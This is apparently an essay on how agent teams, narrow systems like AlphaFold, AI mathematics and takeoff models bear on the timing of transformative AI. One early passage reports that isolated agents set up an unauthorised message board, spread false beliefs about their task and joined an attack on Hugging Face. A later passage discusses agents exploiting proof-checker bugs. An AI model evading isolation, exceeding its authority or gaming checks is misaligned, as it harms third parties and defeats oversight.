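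With D = 20, d = 5 and K = 10, the ratio is about 1.3 at a million examples, so the single model is better. The ratio falls to about 0.45 at a billion examples, where the specialists are better, and their advantage grows with more data.

The derivation assumes a nearly perfect router and tasks that separate cleanly. It also gives the specialists the structure of the problem in advance, while the single model has to learn without it. Large neural networks can discover much of this structure during training, and some already route inputs to different internal "experts". The argument shows that dividing up a problem is valuable, but not that the division has to be between separate agents.

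A better reason to discount the disappointing experiments is that most of their agents had not learned to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts and train agents for teamwork directly. This may be difficult, because OpenAI researchers cited by Imas and colleagues observed that agents trained together can easily settle into working independently.

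One incident suggests that hundreds of agents can nevertheless find each other and act together without an official protocol. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of coordination, though, because the agents spread false beliefs about their task and did something nobody had asked for.

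### Do teams bring the date forward?

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is the most impressive result so far from a large team of AI agents. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the group that produced the proof ran around 10,000 agents at once. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents around, and passed insights between groups. Nobody tried a single agent for comparison, so it's unclear how much the team contributed.

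In an interview that Imas and colleagues cite, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave a rough estimate that less than 10% of recent breakthroughs in general came from coordination among agents, and the rest from what single agents can do over long tasks. *Avalon-M1* also describes tests in which Anthropic ran teams of one to 100 Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks. Larger teams scored higher, but with diminishing returns.

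These results favour the view that teams mainly extend what strong single models can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also places large collectives after the single general model, as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. This is compatible with the patchwork hypothesis, which Franklin also worked on, because agents could form useful networks both before and after AGI.

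Wang's results give some idea of how much time teams might save. Suppose the small Qwen model took a thirtieth as much compute to train as GPT-5.6-sol. If teams could match the larger model on every task, they would bring TAI forward by 2.7 years at the slower growth rate used earlier, 3.6-fold a year, and by 1.4 years at the faster rate of 10.7-fold. But they matched or beat it on only some of the tasks, all of which a program could score. Companies were also using teams of agents by 2025, so a current forecast probably includes part of the gain. Even a tenfold saving in compute, which would bring TAI forward by one to two years, therefore looks generous.

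Teams could matter more for their speed. A thousand agents would do the work of about 28 to 110 if Ord's range held at that scale. Each result would then take 9 to 36 times as much computing, which could be worthwhile for a research project that would otherwise take years. Teams are therefore most promising for research that divides into separate questions with easily checked answers, and only once individual agents can make progress on those questions.

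## AlphaFold: a cheap system that is superhuman at one task

The cheapest route to TAI would be a narrow system that does one extremely valuable task. The best test of that idea so far is AlphaFold 2 (AlphaFold from here on), which Google DeepMind entered in a 2020 competition to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years. Training it took perhaps a two-hundredth of the computation that went into GPT-3, which came out the same year. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Biologists now use AlphaFold routinely, but economic growth has not noticeably changed.

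### The problem and the data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. Typically, a laboratory grows the protein into a crystal, fires X-rays at it, and works out the shape from the pattern they make. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) says one structure costs about $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years.

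A computer can't feasibly find a protein's shape by trying every possible one. Even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026). Trying them all at 10^13 shapes a second would take longer than the age of the universe.

Two collections of data made the problem learnable. One was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories had deposited the structures of around 100,000 different proteins since the 1970s. The other was the billions of protein sequences that biologists had inferred from DNA. Related organisms have slightly different versions of the same protein, and positions in the chain that tend to change together across these versions probably touch in the folded shape.

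### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The program first finds sequences related to the protein and lines them up in a table. A second table holds information about the relative positions of every pair of amino acids in the protein. A neural network with 48 blocks updates each table using the other. It also compares the three pairs within each group of three amino acids, because the distances between them have to form a possible triangle. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart.

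Another network turns these tables into a shape. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point, then moves and rotates each one separately. The program feeds the result back through both networks several times to refine it, and gives each part of the final shape a confidence score.

The developers also made some of their own training data. They used an early version to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new version from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental structures.

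### Accuracy and cost

Every two years since 1994, research groups have competed to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the protein is in the right place. The assessors treat a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. According to Hill and Stein, the winners' average rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. The first version of AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

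AlphaFold predicts a structure in minutes to hours on one graphics chip. It is less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, or when a protein's shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins. It usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may want to know how that shape changes when a particular molecule binds.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network for about 11 days on 128 processor cores but did not give a FLOP total. *FastFold* (2022), which describes a faster way to train the same network, reports a run of 2.81 days at up to 6.02 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or at most about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP in total. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times as much. A more cautious estimate for the original run, which assumes the processors ran at their full rated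 speed, is 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fortieth of GPT-3's total. The competition entry combined five trained networks, so the whole system took several times as much compute as one run.

At the 2020 price in Cotra's video-game example, 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP would have cost about $15,000, much less than one experimental structure. But that excludes the data: at $100,000 each, the 100,000 structures in the archive cost about $10 billion, several hundred thousand times as much as the computation. AlphaFold was cheap for DeepMind because other people had already paid for those structures. For a task without such an archive, the data could easily be the main expense, and a forecast based on compute would leave it out.

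### What AlphaFold changed in biology

DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and, a year later, more than 200 million. Fortune (2025) reports that many graduate students in biology now learn to use AlphaFold as a standard tool.

AlphaFold has not replaced the experiments whose results it predicts. Hill and Stein counted the structures that laboratories deposited from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline after AlphaFold's release. Many experimenters use a prediction as the starting model for interpreting their X-ray data. By the end of the period, among structures solved from X-ray data with a starting model, more than half of those with no close relative in the archive started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with a close relative.

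Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on other research by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that did not. AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about the first group, about 8% of the proteins in a curated database, but it provided the first structures for the rest. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Before the release, research on the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. These are large effects for one tool, but some of the increase may be research that would otherwise have been on the solved proteins.

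In the same comparison, Hill and Stein found no detectable shift in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished.

Mohnen and Gans compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted with high confidence in full, AlphaFold raised the rate of experimental deposits by 41%, and follow-up work on proteins already in the archive by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with novel folds became less common. These results can be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total if laboratories shifted effort from some proteins to others.

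The Innovation Growth Lab, which evaluated AlphaFold with support from Google DeepMind, reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Google DeepMind's (2025) summary, the lab found that AlphaFold users submit over 40% more novel structures, and that these structures are more likely to differ from known ones. But Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and these biologists might have submitted more structures anyway. Mohnen and Gans largely avoid this problem by following the same proteins before and after the release, so their result deserves more weight. If they are right, AlphaFold's success is making the archive less varied, which could make it harder to train a successor for unfamiliar proteins.

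### AI-designed drugs

By October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Developers dropped one earlier candidate in phase 1, and another failed in phase 2a.

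Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, is still preparing for its first clinical trials. In November 2026 it announced $5 billion in new funding and positive preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

It's too early to call this a failure. Drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years, so a project that began with a structure released in July 2021 would normally finish between 2031 and 2036. Even saquinavir, an HIV drug that regulators hurried through during the AIDS epidemic, took six years.

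Trials also limit how much a better starting point can help. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, so only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three. If a predicted structure saves a year on a 12-year project, the project is 8% shorter, but the drug will still probably fail. A system that doubled the phase 2 pass rate would be far more valuable, since it would double the number of successful drugs if the other rates stayed the same. But it would have to predict how a drug affects a whole patient, and each new training example would require giving a drug to people.

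### Why economic growth did not follow

Determining protein structures is a tiny part of the economy. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts the Protein Data Bank at about 213,000 entries, growing by 6.5%, or roughly 14,000 structures, a year. At $100,000 each, a year's new structures cost $1.4 billion. Even if AlphaFold had made all of this work unnecessary, it would have saved only about a thousandth of 1% of world output.

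Any large effect would therefore have to come from how people use the structures, which depends on many slower steps. Hill and Stein describe a laboratory studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known protein helped the researchers guess that three sperm proteins join to recognise the egg. They then had to test this guess with experiments, and published the result in 2024.

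Besides predicting a protein's structure, drug researchers have to show that the protein matters in a disease, find a molecule that binds to it, test that molecule in animals and people, and manufacture it. Hill and Stein think that drug research on the newly predicted proteins may be held up because nobody has yet shown which of them matter in a disease. They doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of all the useful targets, because by one estimate drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of those.

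Scientists report similar delays in other fields. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. They reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

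Progress could be speeding up even as the backlog grows, since scientists may be testing as many ideas as before but choosing better ones. The answers are also self-reported, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the online panels they come from may include too many frequent AI users. Still, 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

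### What a transformative narrow system would need

For a narrow system to transform the economy, its task would have to be a bottleneck for much other work. Protein structures are useful to many biologists, but a missing structure is only one of several things that can delay a project. The system would also need plentiful data. AlphaFold was trained on an archive that took five decades to build, and few fields have anything comparable.

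Testing the results would also have to be cheap, both during training and when people use them. DeepMind could check AlphaFold's predictions against known structures at almost no cost, but a company that wants to know whether a new drug works has to run an expensive trial.

Having many narrow systems does not remove these requirements. Codreanu and colleagues catalogued more than 2,600 specialised AI models for science, with uses from weather forecasting to materials discovery. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and these models haven't visibly changed that. Many of them are recent, so their effects may still come. But the number of systems seems to matter less than whether they remove the delays that limit everyone else.

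Software meets the conditions much better. Public code is abundant, a computer can test many programs in seconds, and nearly every industry uses software. But the best systems for writing software are general language models, so it is unclear whether narrow systems will keep their lead elsewhere.

### Are general models taking over?

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, almost as many as acknowledged using specialised tools such as AlphaFold. So far, scientists mostly use the two for different work. Codreanu and colleagues found that they use language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations in a particular field. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing accounted for over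 half of the average scientist's messages about science.

Broader models have made more progress within biology. Developers train protein language models on huge numbers of sequences, then adapt them to many tasks, including structure prediction. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised protein models. One, xTrimoPGLM-100B, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, around 400 times the lower estimate for AlphaFold. Much of the original cost advantage disappears if training a broad model first is the best way to do a narrow task.

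General agents can also run the specialised systems. Isomorphic Labs already combines its prediction models with agents that reason about biology. A language model that can call AlphaFold doesn't have to learn protein folding, so a narrow system can make the general route slightly cheaper even if it could never be transformative alone. The agents may add to the backlog, though. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies checking the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Robots could do some of the checking, but James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds AI-run virtual laboratories, told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that animal work is much harder to automate.

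## AI in mathematics: superhuman at some tasks and weak at others

In 2026 general language models solved mathematical problems that no expert had been able to solve, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. They were much less reliable at other tasks, such as explaining their own proofs. AlphaFold has a single ability because its developers trained it for a single task. The language models were trained on almost everything, yet their largest lead over experts was in mathematics, probably because a computer can check the work.

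### Training on answers a computer can check

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem many times and a program gives each attempt a mark of 1 or 0. The training then adjusts the model according to

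attempt's mark − average mark for that problem

If four of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average, which makes its steps more likely, and each wrong one is 0.25 below, which makes its steps less likely. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

Hard problems therefore need a lot of attempts. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of including a success, while a thousand have a 63% chance. A program can mark a thousand attempts at almost no cost. An expert who needed an hour for each would take about six months.

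Comparing final answers is the simplest way to mark a model's work, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many important problems ask for a proof. Formal proofs solve both difficulties. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that they break an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Mathematicians write them in special programming languages, the most prominent of which is Lean.

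Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to take experts a long time, and AI was bad at it until recently. In May 2026 Meta published formal versions of 26 textbooks, but these turned out to be full of errors. In September a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. By November the same job took 30 hours. A model that can reliably translate its arguments into Lean can check its own work, including on problems that nobody has solved.

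### From school contests to open problems

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. That was enough for a gold medal, but neither model solved the sixth problem, which a few of the students did.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in May of the next year OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams also reports that in September the company's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to reporting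 collected by Torres (2026) in *No. 035*.

Also in October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of the main assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers and about n³ steps for a network of n points. After decades with only tiny improvements, computer scientists assumed that no substantially faster methods existed. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 steps for APSP.

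Researchers had already shown that a fast method for a problem about triangles in networks would also give fast methods for 3SUM and APSP. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Anthropic's model Claude then found a fast method for a lopsided version of the problem by taking a 1982 matrix multiplication algorithm and keeping only the operations it needed. Combined with this method, the earlier arguments for hardness give faster ways to solve 3SUM and APSP.

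An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, in a session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, connected it to known results and wrote a readable paper. An internal model later verified the main results in Lean.

They had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed, so the missing idea was close to what experts were already doing. People also built on the result quickly. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had given a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any larger odd number of terms.

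### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had found a new result on a related question while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

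Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20. By his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had the plan to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, for example, chaining together √X copies of a standard construction to handle a sum of length X, which means a chain of a thousand for a sum of a million terms.

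This was a months-long collaboration, so it is weaker evidence than 3SUM of what a model can do alone. But no expert had managed it without AI in more than 150 years. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, which the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public on the same day, a year earlier than planned. Torres notes that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within hours.

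Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper, so confidence in it depends on how well it has been checked. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that the proof is correct, on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is the one stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

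The last check matters because AI models have become good at finding bugs, including bugs in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent do so unprompted. He therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

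### What the proofs cost

OpenAI has published the most about its costs. Its agents took about 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, and used 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which works out at $50 per million tokens. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost $6.5 million, more than six times the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim. OpenAI used an unreleased model whose real cost is unknown, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also puts the spending in the millions.

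The 3SUM session used 16 million output tokens, which would cost $800 at the same $50 per million. That excludes the cost of the text the model read and of any sessions in which it found nothing. Still, the output lengths for the two results differ by a factor of about 8,000, so there is no typical price for a major discovery.

Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power the Riemann proof took, as Grey Enlightenment complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). Writing out the 17 million lines of code once would take 255 million tokens, assuming 15 tokens per line, or about $13,000 at the same price. This is a very low minimum, because months of failed attempts and reasoning must have cost far more.

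These costs do not include training. The results came from the companies' most advanced general models, and no small system trained only for mathematics has done anything similar. Building a system with such uneven abilities is not cheap, even though using it is.

### Weak points of the same models

Claude and its collaborators could produce a correct proof more easily than an understandable one. Written versions of the Riemann argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Alpöge thinks the proof will become much simpler, perhaps very soon.

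Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof OpenAI released with it. The theorem has a valid formal proof, but that doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Lean can check a formal proof, but no program checks whether an explanation is faithful to it, so this is the kind of weakness one would expect from the training method.

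Claude also judged its own field poorly. When asked how likely it was that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was not wondering why someone was asking. This is evidence from only one question, though, and human forecasters did badly on similar ones.

Williams speculates that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A fair comparison needs a test that measures many abilities in the same way.

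In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision, speed, and both storing and retrieving long-term memories. They score each ability out of ten points, using questions like those that psychologists give to people.

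GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only four points for vision. It got none for storing long-term memories because it retained nothing new from one conversation to the next, a gap that would prevent a person from learning a job by doing it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap by letting a model read very long documents or look up its old notes.

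These scores are for the generation of models that won gold at the Olympiad, a year before the Riemann proof, so some of the gaps may have narrowed since. The rise from 27 to 57 in about two years was uneven, with mathematics going from four points to ten while memory storage stayed at zero.

### What forecasters can miss

A model needs only the mathematical skills of a well-educated adult, up to about calculus, to earn this test's full ten points for mathematics, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. If GPT-5 had gained that ability and nothing else, its total would still have been 57, and a forecaster waiting for a score near 100 would have seen no change.

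The cap is reasonable for measuring generality, since without it one exceptional skill could make up for nine missing ones. It is a problem only for forecasters who use the total to predict when TAI will arrive, because they need to know how valuable AI's strongest abilities are and whether people can supply the rest. Other ways of combining the scores can give too much weight to a missing skill. With the harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues use for a firm's skills, a single zero would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

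Forecasters who followed mathematics were also surprised. In July, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts often, so their true expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

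Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One such miss means little, because events with a 10% chance do happen. But it is some evidence for a higher forecast, since anyone who had said 50% gave the outcome five times the probability, and all of these errors were underestimates.

If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, developers will reach Cotra's medium-horizon estimate for a transformative model in 2031. On that estimate, superhuman mathematics came about five years before transformative AI (TAI) would. An unbalanced system could bring TAI forward by a similar amount if the field in which it excelled could transform the world by itself.

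### From theorems to the economy

Mathematics probably isn't such a field, at least over a few years. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had written hundreds of papers on its consequences. Anybody who had a practical use for it could already act as though it were proved. Practical uses of the Navier–Stokes result may be years away, if they ever come, according to Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*

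The 3SUM result overturned what experts believed, but the new algorithm saves very little time. For a list of a billion numbers, n² divided by n^1.9992 is about 1.017, so the algorithm would be 1.7% faster if each step took as long as before, which is a generous assumption. The time would be halved only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say that the exponents can certainly be improved, and they are mainly interested in what the method reveals about other problems.

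The stronger case for an economic effect rests on AI's mathematical skill rather than the theorems it proves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including AI research. Williams agrees that the proof resembles some of the mathematical work involved in improving models, but thinks nobody knows how far the ability carries over. A computer can easily check a Lean proof, whereas testing an idea for training a better model may require a large experiment.

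## Davidson's takeoff model: what happens when AI can do only some of the work

An AI system might make the whole economy grow ten times faster if it takes over a large enough share of all work, but not if it excels only in one small field. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who also led the study of compute-equivalent gain, built a model of this for Open Philanthropy. The model replaces Cotra's single threshold with a range, from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Within this range AI already speeds up its own development, but how much it speeds up the economy depends on the work still left to people.

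### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that depends on the brain. Even a plumber's job includes some, such as diagnosing the problem and choosing a repair. The report weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. The world's workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so AI that took over 20% of the tasks would add about $10 trillion a year.

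A task counts only if AI can do it "readily", meaning that organisations would profit from using AI for it and could rearrange their work to do so within a year. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to replace everybody who does it. Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could bring AI to 5% of tasks, and at 50% it might already be transforming the world.

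In this model, AGI can be one system or a collection of systems, and Davidson thought a collection was the more natural reading. AI services and teams of specialists would therefore count. But the model ties the share of tasks AI can do to the size of the largest training run, so it can't estimate when a collection of cheap specialists that needs no large run would arrive.

Davidson's best guess was that AI would need 10^32 FLOP of effective compute (measured with 2020 algorithms) to do 20% of tasks and 10^36 to do them all. This 10,000-fold gap is very uncertain, and Open Philanthropy gives a plausible range from tenfold to 100-million-fold. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. A comparison of brain size with IQ suggested only about 100-fold, but it treats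 intelligence as a single scale. If AI is far better at some tasks than others, the first 20% could come long before the rest. But partly automating a job is awkward, so AI that can usefully take over a fifth of most people's work may be nearly able to take over all of it.

### The feedback loop

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

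In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" to the value of AI once it can do about 6% of tasks. Developers then triple the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run every year until they reach a limit, and total spending on chips doubles every three years. Research budgets also grow faster. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research leads to about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys, while each doubling for software research leads to about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

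AI also does part of the research. If it does half of the tasks in chip design, engineers can concentrate on the other half, and progress per year at least doubles. Automation in the wider economy raises GDP, which pays for still larger training runs. These runs produce AI that can do the next tasks, and the cycle repeats.

In the model, going from 20% to 100% took about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with help from AI. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, which gave a median of about three years and an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's method with the same training requirements. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to help from partly capable AI.

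Uneven abilities can therefore bring AGI forward. For a given AGI requirement, a wider gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100% puts useful systems within reach earlier, so they have longer to speed up the remaining research.

The model leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to use. Its dates therefore refer to when AI could do all cognitive work, and companies might take years longer to hand the work over. Its growth rates are also out of date, and Crox's recalculation with corrected rates moved the median to 2030. Even without feedback, effective compute would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.9 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 7.2 years at 3.6-fold.

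### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous", is a later model that uses Davidson's gap, with a fuller account of investment. In the model, every tenfold increase in effective compute within the gap automates the same additional share of tasks. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to give people the most consumption over time.

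Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default simulation may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

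Some of GATE's other results are hard to believe. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. The default simulation has the economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. GATE overstates growth by assuming that AI can replace any worker without needing a robot, but understates it by leaving out technological progress outside AI. Epoch AI recommends using it to study how the economy might respond to automation, rather than to predict growth in a particular year.

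### Weak links

Most economists expect far less growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of extra growth that range from 0.25–0.6%, in work for the OECD, to 30%, from Epoch AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production is like a chain limited by its weakest links, so making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong may achieve little. Similarly, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in cold weather, and its other parts could not make up for the failure. People have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to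 decide which matrix to invert. Although people use far more information technology than they did in the mid-1980s, it has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of US output since then because its price has fallen so quickly.

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti developed the argument. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they calculate that if everything software now does became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2%, which is software's share of the economy. Making all cognitive labour free and unlimited, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure from Jones's latest journal article, a 19% gain from AI that replaces half of the economy's inputs.

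These gains are far smaller than GATE's, partly because the calculation assumes that workers don't switch tasks. In GATE's default simulation, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones.

### If AI does its share for free

A toy economy shows what moving workers can achieve. Suppose that output requires every task in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe, and that people initially do all the work. AI then takes over a share s of the tasks, at no cost and in any quantity. If the displaced workers spread out over the other tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, and output rises by the same factor:

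new output / old output = 1/(1 − s)

Output doubles if AI takes over half the work and rises tenfold if it takes over 90%. If this happens steadily over ten years, the economy grows by about 7% a year in the first case and 26% in the second. Cotra's test, a doubling every 2.5 years, requires growth of about 32% a year. Over ten years, output would grow 16-fold, so AI would have to take over about 94% of the work. If ordinary growth continues alongside automation, about 92% is enough.

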